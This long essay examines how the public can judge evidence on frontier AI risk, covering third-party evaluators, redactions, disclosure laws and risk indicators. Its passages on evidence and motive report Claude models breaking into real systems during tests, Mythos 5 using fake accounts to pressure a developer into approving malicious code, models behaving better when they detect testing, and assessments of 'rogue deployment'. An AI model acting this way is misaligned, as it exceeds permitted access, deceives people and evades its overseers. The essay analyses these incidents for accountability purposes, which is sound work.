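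## Who can check the evidence on the public's behalf?

Feynman's viewers could check his demonstration with a clamp and a glass of iced water. Very little evidence about frontier models is that easy to check, so most people have to rely on somebody else to do it. How much they must take on trust depends on the kind of evidence.

| Kind of evidence | Example from 2026 | Who can check it | What the public still takes on trust |
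|---|---|---|---|
| A result anyone can verify | A computer-checked proof, or a published attack on a cipher | Anyone with the right software or training | How the AI found it |
| A test outsiders can repeat | A public benchmark run on a released model | Anyone who can pay for access | That the model behaves the same way outside the test |
| Raw records seen by a third-party evaluator | The agents' records from the Hugging Face attack | The evaluator | That the records are complete and the evaluator is honest and competent |
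| A company's summary | A published risk report | The company's staff | Nearly everything |

### From proofs to company summaries

A computer-checked proof requires the least trust. Its author writes every step in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program confirms that each step follows from earlier ones. Readers only have to trust that the program works and that the formal statement means what the author says it means. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem passed such a check in September 2026, but the check could not show how OpenAI had found the proof. That month, Live Science reported mathematician Tristan Buckmaster's claim that the company took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

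Other cryptographers can work through a published attack on a cryptographic scheme, so it comes close to a proof. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures, that a Claude model found while working with one researcher. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Experts had reviewed the scheme for two years without finding the attack. HAWK's designers withdrew their proposal the next day, and their withdrawal is better evidence that the attack works than any statement from Anthropic.

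Tests that outsiders can repeat require somewhat more trust. If a company exaggerates a released model's score on a public benchmark, somebody will probably rerun the benchmark and notice. But outsiders can only test the released version, which may be weaker than the one the company uses internally, and a model may behave better than usual if it detects that it is being tested.

When only an evaluator sees the raw records, the records also have to be complete. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests and reported three incidents in which Claude models had got into other organisations' real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some records. Staff discovered the gap in August while preparing material for METR, the non-profit evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack,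 and found a fourth incident in the missed records. The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. But Claude reviewed the 9.2 million records flagged by the first stage of this wider search, so a sceptic might want a different reviewer for those.

Readers must take the most on trust when they rely on a company's own summary, even when nobody means to mislead them. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that relied partly on a survey of how its own staff used its models. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much about the overall risk. A member of the public could not have found the counting error from the summary.

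### Why a verified capability is not yet a danger

The HAWK attack was real, but it endangered nobody directly because no one had deployed HAWK. A capability causes harm only if either someone gets hold of the model and misuses it or the model misbehaves on its own, and the defences then fail.

Suppose outsiders think there is a 50% chance that a model can break into hospital networks. If it can, they think there is a 20% chance that criminals will obtain it, and then a 30% chance that an attack will succeed before the hospitals fix the flaw. The chance of harm is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 3%. If a convincing test shows that the model can break in, the first figure rises to 100% and the chance of harm to 6%, but the other two figures are still guesses.

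METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It assessed the models' means, motive and opportunity, whereas an ordinary capability test covers only the means. It concluded that the models plausibly had all three for starting a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make it hard to shut down.

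Motive is the hardest of the three to check. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise, with internet access on and Anthropic's hacking safeguards off, the model went beyond what the exercise allowed in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026)). In one case it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. They had much the same records, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being tested. Improved training would mean the danger has fallen, but if the models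 knew they were being tested, it may only be harder to see.

### How a layperson can judge the experts

When experts disagree, a layperson can still judge which to trust. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five things a layperson can look at: how well each expert answers the other's arguments, whether other experts agree, what qualifications they have, what interests might bias them, and how often they have been right before. Many expert claims become easy to check later. For example, anyone can check a predicted eclipse by watching the sky on the day, though few people can calculate the date themselves.

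The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson turned similar ideas into a practical test in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011). A layperson first judges whether a speaker has expertise in the field, is honest, and behaves responsibly towards other researchers, for example by submitting work for review and not repeating a claim after others have refuted it. Conflicts of interest and a record of misleading statements count against honesty. The layperson then looks for a consensus among the experts who pass. Anderson applied the test to global warming and thought anyone with a basic education and an internet connection could do the same.

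AI developers do very well on expertise, since nobody else knows their unreleased models as well. They do worse on interests, because their staff often own shares and the companies profit from looking both powerful and safe. Their record on honesty is mixed. Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident against its own interest, but METR later showed that the public version of one of the company's reports omitted doubts it had expressed in the private version.

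Third-party evaluators usually know less about a particular model than its developer but have less to gain from a favourable result, though they depend on the developer for future access. Critics outside the industry mostly lack access, but this matters little when they are criticising something public. They can find out who funds an evaluator, for example, without understanding how a model works. Critics have interests too, and some are businesses that would prefer no new AI rules. In *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026), the investor Gavin Baker tries to judge honesty and interests separately, calling Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sincere in proposing new rules but adding that they would be good for Anthropic's business.

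Agreement among experts counts for less when they got their opinion from the same source. Suppose an expert is three times as likely to endorse a true claim as a false one. One endorsement raises even odds to 3 to 1, a 75% chance that the claim is true. Three independent endorsements raise them to 27 to 1, or about 96%. If two of the three experts just follow the first, the odds stay at 3 to 1. AI safety organisations often share funders, offices and former colleagues, so a joint statement from a dozen of them is weaker evidence than a dozen separate conclusions. It is still stronger evidence than one organisation's conclusion if they did their own tests.

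Anderson's test works well for climate change because nearly all climate scientists agree on the cause. It does not settle whether AI will escape human control, because qualified researchers disagree widely. A layperson can use the test to dismiss careless or dishonest speakers, but reasonable people will remain on both sides.

### The case for publishing the evidence

Ajeya Cotra, who helped run METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, wants the public to have to rely less on trusting evaluators. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued in September that it was too early to talk about "verifying" AI companies' claims, because most of them are too vague to verify or disprove. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI would try to escape human control. Cotra therefore wants investigators to work like scientists, testing hypotheses about the risk and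 publishing as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie about what they saw, but they could judge for themselves what it meant.

Cotra expects three benefits:

- AI companies would learn what their competitors do about safety in enough detail to copy it, which they rarely can through private channels.
- Scientists outside the companies could join the debate about safety standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but gain much less from going faster.
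- Other researchers could tell competent evaluators from weak or overly friendly ones.

Laypeople would benefit most from the last of these. Few of them will read a hundred pages of agent records, but they can see whether independent scientists who have read them found the evaluator's conclusions sound. Goldman's advice to look at experts' qualifications and at what other experts think works only if those other experts have the evidence to examine.

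Cotra was also arguing for a standard that her own employer, METR, tries to meet, and she concedes that METR has not fully met it. Its Hugging Face report included an appendix on methods but not the prompts or code that its researchers used. Still, publishing evidence makes an evaluator's mistakes easier to find, so her position is less self-serving than asking the public to trust METR.

Companies can object that a report that helps competitors copy safety methods may also help them copy everything else. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed much greater openness. Under its *Plan A*, everyone could see almost anything an AI researcher could see, and anyone could run the same experiments (discussed in Cotra, *Total research transparency would be nice*, July 2026). The plan depends on the United States and China jointly regulating frontier AI. Without such a deal, total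 openness would give the most dangerous methods to anyone able to use them.

### What METR could and could not publish in 2026

METR starts its recent reports by stating whether a company redacted anything and whether the redacted material mattered to the conclusions. The terms behind these statements changed several times during the year.

METR's May report on four companies was the first in which the companies had no right to approve the final text. But each could redact its own information, or quietly withdraw before approving what METR could publish about it. METR admitted that its need for good working relationships had influenced its choices. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

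On 1 September METR (2026) published a short assessment of how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. METR relied mainly on what Anthropic had told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and had ten working days to run a few tests of its own.

A month and a half later, METR reviewed Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk as of July was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples missing from the public version, they also thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked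 from outside.

That review was more useful to the public than a pass or fail, because readers who learn that a model is safe because it is weak know that this will stop being true as models improve.

In the November study, METR had much better access, but more was hidden from the public. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, because a company whose models help build their successors could advance too quickly for anyone to oversee. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR time with its researchers, scores for unreleased models and internal training measurements. METR did not ask to run the unreleased models itself.

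Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised by a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. Its main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October, but this estimate was subjective, and outsiders are poorly placed to assess it.

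METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. METR published its main conclusions freely, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it noted that some redactions were hard to describe, and that readers had to rely on its judgement more than they ideally should.

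The work still revealed something the public would not otherwise have known. As Brinsa points out, Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than double, but Anthropic conceded in the private version that it could plausibly be more. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the same report, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but also found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

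| METR publication (2026) | Main evidence | The company's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| May, report on four companies | Internal models and non-public information | Redact its own information, or withdraw |
| September, assessment of Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's answers and scores, plus a few tests | Review and edit |
| October, review of the case on misalignment | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto or redact (it did neither) |
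| November, study of research speed | Internal measurements and interviews | Redact any non-public information |

Investigators of serious incidents would need more than this. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants them to be able to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for the causes of the behaviour. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but a narrower one could give the public the basic facts sooner.

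### Is METR independent?

In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators such as METR the same sort of access that employees have, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. By mid-October six METR staff were working in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot send its supervisors away. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it examines. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside under the standards that accountants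 must meet.

The objection about authority is hard to answer, because an evaluator that can only publish its findings has little power over a company that controls the evaluator's access and evidence. But METR's own statements don't support the idea that it could act like a bank supervisor, and a weak check can still give the public information it would otherwise lack.

METR did not charge for the September assessment, but it acknowledges on its website that AI companies have given it free access to their models and free tokens, the units in which they sell the use of those models. Olson reports that industry sceptics see a long list of financial and personal ties between METR and Anthropic, and that competitors would not accept METR as a referee. Much of the funding for AI safety research also comes from donors who worry about human extinction, often through effective altruism, a movement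 that tries to direct donations where they do the most good. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, points to the same donors, and to the same people moving between companies, charities and the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group that promotes independent testing.

These ties could bias an evaluator in opposite directions, and the two biases may not cancel out. Dependence on a company's goodwill could soften the evaluator's criticism, while donors who fear extinction could make it quicker to see danger. METR has criticised Anthropic's reports, which is evidence that it doesn't simply serve the company, but its decision in May to leave out some unflattering claims shows that the pressure to soften criticism was real. Readers can therefore put somewhat more weight on METR's criticisms than on its reassurances on questions where a company would want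 good news.

The Forum has written rules for its members, but Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that their check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that they do nothing about an evaluator's hope of being invited back. Accountancy has dealt with similar problems. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, and Andersen failed to stop a huge accounting fraud. US law has since barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. It also bars a firm from auditing a company for a year if a member of its audit team leaves to run that company's finances.

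Paying evaluators is already a problem in AI. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, while conceding that pooled or government funding would be better. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* proposes that companies pay into an independent non-profit body that would fund evaluators. It also recommends that Congress authorise an industry body that could certify evaluators and enforce standards. Funding evaluators through the non-profit would stop a company from punishing a critic by cutting its fees, but only a legal right of access could stop the company from shutting the critic out.

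### Reasons for secrecy, and partial remedies

Like instructions for making a weapon, a list of the attacks that a company's monitoring missed should stay secret, because it would help the next attacker. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives misuse as one reason for withholding information and the commercial sensitivity of details such as computing power or training as another.

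Trade secrets are the most awkward case. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the November redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. Both could be true, because if rivals sped up, the public might be less safe and Anthropic would lose its lead. An outsider who cannot see the material cannot tell which concern was the reason for a particular redaction. In September, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic and OpenAI had said they would let evaluators publish with only limited redaction. Removing most of the most informative evidence is hard to reconcile with that statement, even if each redaction was reasonable.

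Staged disclosure helps with dangers that defenders can fix. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes that whoever discovers a dangerous capability should report it to a government clearing house, which would pass important reports to the agencies and companies that could prepare a defence before the public heard about it. The idea comes from software security, where researchers commonly give a manufacturer about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. O'Brien and colleagues want to give defenders as much time as possible, but without a similar deadline, staged disclosure could become permanent secrecy.

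If evidence can never become public, someone the company or government trusts with it has to inspect it. METR (2026) described six levels of confidentiality for such work. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which company's unreleased model they are studying, and they refer to it by a code name. Inspectors under rules like these may have extensive access but can disclose very little of what they learn. Arms-control researchers have worked on this problem since the 1990s, when the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed equipment that could measure a secret object and show inspectors only whether it passed an agreed test. A dangerous AI test could similarly be run in a secure facility, with the question, the rules and a yes-or-no answer made public.

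Rival evaluators can partly make up for what the public cannot see. Anthropic also works with Accenture and SecureBio, a group specialising in biological risks, and was in early talks with Hugging Face in October. If two groups with different funders see the same evidence and agree, a layperson learns more than from either alone. If they disagree, as the British institute and Anthropic did over Mythos 5, the public learns what is uncertain. The arrangement fails if the company chooses only friendly evaluators or gives each one a different part of the evidence.

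A published redaction log would list each cut, the type of material removed, the reason for removing it and how much it matters to the conclusion. METR's November table is an early version. US courts developed something similar for government secrets in the 1970s. An agency that withholds records must usually list them and justify withholding each one, and a judge can inspect the originals in private. AI evaluators have no such judge, so if METR thinks a redaction is unjustified and Anthropic disagrees, Anthropic's decision stands.

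Disclosure rules could also encourage developers to avoid discovering risks, according to PulseAugur's summary of a METR proposal on what companies should reveal. Requiring certain tests as well would reduce that temptation.

### What the law makes public

As of December 2026, the law gives the public more company documents than it did two years earlier, but very little raw evidence. Under California's SB 53, which took effect in January, large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks and how far outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must keep the full version for five years and provide something close to a redaction log, describing and justifying what they removed as far as they safely can.

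The most sensitive reports under SB 53 go to officials. A developer normally has 15 days to tell the state's emergency office about a critical safety incident, and the public has no right to request the report. The office must publish anonymised summaries every year, starting in 2027. Whistleblower protections may also help the public learn things that a company would rather not disclose.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, but only from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier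 AI*, July 2026). The models on sale in December 2026 will probably be several generations old by then.

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a way to show that they are meeting their duties under the AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models send their safety frameworks and detailed model reports to the EU's AI Office. They publish summaries only where needed to assess or reduce the risks, so officials may learn a good deal that the public does not. The code also expects independent outside evaluation, with exceptions.

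California's law and the EU code mostly give the public summaries written by the companies, the kind of evidence that requires the most trust. Neither gives outside scientists a general right to examine a model's test records. For now, such access depends largely on agreements that the company can change, like the one between METR and Anthropic. Elected representatives can at least question the evaluators, as a US Senate subcommittee did when METR's president testified about AI agents on 30 September (Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

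### If the experts never agree in time

Better access may not settle the most important disagreements. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He chose this number, which he does not claim is precise, because several basic debates about the future of AI are unresolved and he does not expect anyone to resolve them until it is too late to change course. He concludes that we should pause now.

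There is good reason to think Irving is right about the debates, because they concern systems that do not exist yet, and a test of a current model can only suggest how a much more capable one would behave. Experts can disagree even about models they can already study, as the dispute over why newer Claude models behaved better shows. It is less clear that an unresolved debate favours a pause. Someone who puts the risk at 1%, or who expects a pause to hand the lead to a less careful developer, could accept everything Irving says about uncertainty and still oppose a pause.

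An evaluator can settle narrower questions that such a decision depends on, such as whether a model broke out of a test, whether a company's public report matches its private one, and whether a promised safeguard was switched on. Each side can also say in advance which result would change its mind. If Anthropic's models are low-risk mainly because they lack certain abilities, as METR believes, the company and its critics could agree on tests for those abilities before the next model is ready.

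Experts have no special right to decide how much risk to accept for the sake of AI's benefits, however much access they are given, because that is not a technical question. Voters could decide it even while experts disagree, if evaluators told them plainly which facts the experts agree on, where they differ and what evidence a company has withheld.

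## How should public indicators of AI risk be designed?

Few voters will read an evaluator's report, but many might follow a risk indicator that appeared regularly and had a definite meaning. Other fields have published warning scales for decades, with mixed results. WHO's old pandemic phases confused people because they measured how far a virus had spread, while the public expected them to measure its severity. Five scales from outside health show what else can go right or wrong.

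| Scale | What it measures | Who decides | What response follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famine classification | Hunger, child malnutrition and deaths in an area | Analysts in the country, then an independent review committee | None automatically, though donors use it to direct aid |
| Torino asteroid scale | The chance and energy of an impact | Astronomers, using published observations | Each level states who should pay attention, and formal warnings start at a 1% chance |
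| International nuclear event scale | How serious an event was | The country where it happened | None, since the scale is for communication only |
| US colour-coded terror alert (2002 to 2011) | Officials' judgement of the risk of attack | The Secretary of Homeland Security | Extra security, with little advice for the public |
| Doomsday Clock | Experts' judgement of how close humanity is to destroying itself | A board chosen by a magazine | None |

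### Famine, asteroids and terror alerts

The famine scale, formally the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, has five phases. The worst is famine, which has three criteria:

- at least 20% of households have an extreme lack of food;
- at least 30% of young children are acutely malnourished;
- at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation, or from disease combined with malnutrition.

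If analysts think an area has reached this phase, a committee of independent experts reviews the evidence. Requiring all three criteria protects against false alarms, because three different measures would have to be wrong in the same direction. It also makes a famine easier to miss, since a government could prevent a classification by blocking a single survey. The rules therefore allow a classification on clear evidence for two criteria if the third has probably been met too. Sudan's government withdrew from the system in December 2024, but a report that found famine in five areas was still published shortly afterwards. An AI company should likewise be unable to block the publication of an indicator by refusing to cooperate.

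The main weakness of the famine criteria is that one of them is based on deaths. The United Nations declared a famine in Somalia in July 2011. Francesco Checchi and Courtland Robinson later estimated that about 258,000 more people than usual died between October 2010 and April 2012, a large share of them before the declaration. Forecasters had warned of a crisis since 2010, and the lower phases exist so that donors can act sooner. An AI scale whose top level required proof of mass harm would have the same problem, so its lower levels need their own responses.

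The Torino scale, which rates the danger of asteroid impacts from 0 to 10, had an unusually public test in 2025. In December 2024 a telescope in Chile found 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 40 to 90 metres across. A month later its estimated chance of hitting Earth in December 2032 passed 1%, which put it at level 3. NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February 2025. Within a week it fell to a few thousandths of 1%, and the asteroid returned to level 0.

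The chance of an impact rose because astronomers had a better idea of where the asteroid would be, not because it had become more dangerous. They begin with a long strip of space where the asteroid might be on the date of the possible impact. If Earth covers 1% of the strip, the chance of an impact is about 1%. If new observations cut the strip to a third of its length and Earth is still inside, the chance rises to about 3%. Further observations usually leave Earth outside the strip, and the chance drops to almost nothing. The official description of level 3 warns readers that new observations will most likely return the object to 0. The response was also planned in advance. Because the chance had passed 1%, an international network of astronomers issued a formal notice, and space agencies began to discuss what they could do. NASA, the European Space Agency and a group in Italy each calculated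 the odds from shared observations.

The nuclear event scale rates events from 0 to 7 after they happen. Japan rated the Fukushima accident 4 on 12 March 2011, 5 on 18 March and 7 on 12 April, although most of the radioactive release had happened in March. Countries have an interest in rating their own accidents low, but a lack of good measurements also explains much of the delay in this case. A similar scale for AI incidents would help people compare past incidents, such as break-ins, but would not warn them of future ones.

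The American terror alert had five colours, from green to red. The government never published the criteria for changing the colour, and the national level never fell below yellow, the middle one. During orange alerts, officials told people to be more vigilant but seldom said what to look for. The US Conference of Mayors estimated in 2003 that cities were spending about $70 million a week on extra security during the Iraq war and the accompanying orange alert. Tom Ridge, who had run the system, wrote in 2009 that colleagues had pressed him to raise the level just before the 2004 presidential election. Others involved denied any political motive, and without published criteria outsiders could not judge who was right. In 2011 the government switched to alerts that describe a particular threat, advise people what to do and expire on a set date.

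The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has published the Doomsday Clock since 1947. The artist who drew the first one set it at seven minutes to midnight largely because that looked good on the cover. A board of experts now sets the time each year, and in January 2026 it chose 85 seconds to midnight, the closest yet. The Clock attracts wide attention, and the board explains its reasons at length. But no observation could show that the right setting was 200 seconds rather than 85, so the Clock cannot build a track record that would help the public decide whether to trust it.

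### How many alarms would be false?

Even a good indicator produces many false alarms when the danger is rare. Suppose that a danger is present in 2% of periods, say quarters of a year. The indicator raises an alarm in 90% of the dangerous periods and, by mistake, in 5% of the safe ones. Over 1,000 periods the results would be:

| | Danger present | Danger absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18 | 49 | 67 |
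| No alarm | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms are real, so an alarm raises the chance of danger from 2% to 27%. If a second test with the same error rates also raises an alarm, the chance rises to about 87%. The odds of danger after one alarm are 18 to 49, and the second alarm multiplies them by 18 because an alarm is 18 times as likely in a dangerous period (90%) as in a safe one (5%).

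The second step works only if the tests are independent given the true state, meaning that a mistake in one does not make a mistake in the other more likely. Two teams that use the same practice computers and scoring software could easily make the same mistake. If half of all false alarms came from a shared flaw that would trip both tests, the chance of danger after two alarms would be only about 39%. A government that wants the benefit of a second test therefore has to pay for one that is built separately.

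Whether a 27% probability of danger justifies a measure depends on the measure's cost relative to the loss it would avert. If acting costs *C* and would avert a loss *L* if the danger is real, then acting is worthwhile when the probability of danger *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. If a measure costs a tenth of the loss it would avert, the threshold is 10%, so one alarm is enough. If it costs half of the loss, the threshold is 50%, and officials should wait for the second alarm. This is a reason to attach a low-cost measure, such as delaying a release, to the first alarm and keep the costly ones for a confirmed alarm.

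An indicator is useful only if it can change a decision. In this example, the chance of danger is 0.2% when there is no alarm and 27% when there is one. If *C*/*L* is below 0.2%, the measure is worth taking whatever the indicator shows, and if it is above 27%, a single alarm is not enough to justify it. People who think an AI catastrophe would be thousands of times worse than a pause will often put *C*/*L* below 0.2%, and an indicator won't settle their disagreement with others.

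The weakest input is the assumption that the danger is present in 2% of periods. Forecasters can count past tornadoes, but nobody knows how often a frontier model is dangerous enough to justify an emergency measure. If the danger were present in only 0.2% of periods, the same alarm would mean about a 3.5% chance that it is present. Publishers of an indicator should therefore report its error rates, so that readers can combine them with their own view of how common the danger is.

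### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

Tornado warnings are the best-studied case, because about three in four American warnings are false alarms. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. After adjusting for differences such as the strength of the tornado, they found that an increase of one standard deviation in an area's share of false alarms raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%.

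Surveys give a less consistent picture. Joseph Trainor and colleagues found in 2015 that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter or other precautions. But a county's actual false alarm record did not predict how many false alarms people thought there had been, so it is unclear why the two were linked. In a 2019 study, JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found no link between a county's false alarm record and whether people took precautions. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take them.

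The study by Simmons and Sutter deserves the most weight on whether false alarms do harm, because it counted deaths rather than relying on people's accounts of their own behaviour. But Americans still respond to tornado warnings after decades in which most were false, so a single mistake is unlikely to destroy a warning system. It probably helps that sheltering takes only a few minutes and that people can often see storm damage nearby. A false alarm that closed a computing centre would cost far more and leave no visible sign of danger. AI indicators may therefore have less room for error, especially at the levels that trigger the harshest measures.

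### How to find a canary

An alarm also has to come early enough. In 2021, Cremer and Whittlestone proposed identifying "canaries", milestones that would show a larger advance was coming. Their method starts with a particular event, such as AI becoming able to manipulate an election.

Researchers then ask experts what is holding the technology back. Cremer and Whittlestone advise asking experts only about their own fields. A machine-learning researcher can describe the limits of the methods she uses, and a psychologist can name human abilities that machines lack. For election manipulation, Cremer and Whittlestone would interview people who run online political campaigns, who might report that voters stop chatting once they realise they are talking to a bot. Overcoming each limitation becomes a milestone, in this case a bot that can keep a conversation going.

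Next, the experts draw a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from one milestone to another wherever progress on the first would enable progress on the second. They debate the arrows and vote if they cannot agree. The canaries are the milestones with many outgoing arrows and any bottleneck that lies on every route to a major milestone.

As a trial, Cremer and Whittlestone used interviews with 25 experts about what stood between the AI of the time and human-level performance on economically relevant tasks. They drew the graph themselves and identified three candidate milestones: representing a situation as separate parts that can be recombined, storing and reusing knowledge flexibly, and reasoning about things that cannot be observed directly. All three were reasonable guesses, but none came with a test that would show when AI had reached it, which a public indicator needs. By 2026, when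 AI was proving famous mathematical conjectures, people could still argue about whether AI had reached each of them.

Hacking is easier to map in this way. One plausible chain runs from finding a software flaw, to turning it into a working attack, to combining attacks to take over a whole network, to doing so unnoticed. If experts agreed that turning flaws into attacks led to most of the later abilities, a test of that skill would be the canary. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench would then have been a signal to start a public debate about the later steps. But Astra was already close to the top of OpenAI's scale for hacking when it got that score, and such late warning is the method's main weakness. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that reaching a canary could lead to very rapid progress, which would leave little time for debate, and that a good map could help developers decide what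 to work on next. They would accept some false positives to miss fewer real advances, which makes sense if an alarm leads only to a debate.

### What current AI measures track

None of the existing AI measures has all the features of a good public indicator.

| Measure | What it tracks | Who can check it | Response it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | How long a task a model can complete | Outsiders, in part, for released models | None |
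| Epoch Capabilities Index | Overall capability across many benchmarks | Anyone with the published scores | None |
| Incident databases | Reported harm | Anyone who reads the cited reports | None |
| Safety scorecards | Mostly what companies promise and disclose | Anyone who reads the companies' documents | None |
| Company thresholds | Dangerous capabilities chosen by the company | Mainly the company | Safeguards, delay or a halt |

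In general, the measures that outsiders can check are not tied to any response, and the companies control most of the thresholds that are.

METR's time horizon is perhaps the easiest indicator to understand. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI models attempt the same ones. A model's horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. METR found in 2025 that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A one-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can replace a worker for an hour, since real jobs are messier than test tasks and most employers wouldn't accept a 50% success rate.

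The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines dozens of benchmarks. It uses a statistical model to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how capable each AI model is, which allows comparisons between models tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score grew almost twice as fast over the last two years of its data as over the two years before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. These indices are good evidence that AI is improving quickly, but they do not show which danger is growing, because they combine skills as different as answering chemistry questions and breaking into computers.

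Incident databases are closer to measuring harm. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit group, collects mostly press reports. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 new incidents in the database for 2024, 56% more than in 2023. The number of people using AI was also growing fast, so harm per user may have risen or fallen. Aviation authorities avoid this problem by counting accidents per flight. Press reports also miss incidents that companies keep quiet, and growing public interest can raise the count even if the danger hasn't changed.

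The Future of Life Institute's scorecard gives AI companies letter grades, and the best overall grade in its December 2025 edition was a C+. Different scorecards can rank the same companies differently. SaferAI, a non-profit that scores safety frameworks, rated Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%, while the website AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI looked only at what each company's written framework promised, while AI Lab Watch included a broader range of evidence. A citizen who saw only one of these scores could easily mistake it for a measure of how dangerous the company's models are.

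### How companies' own thresholds score

SaferAI's scores come from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which rated 12 companies' frameworks, mostly as they stood in 2025, against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

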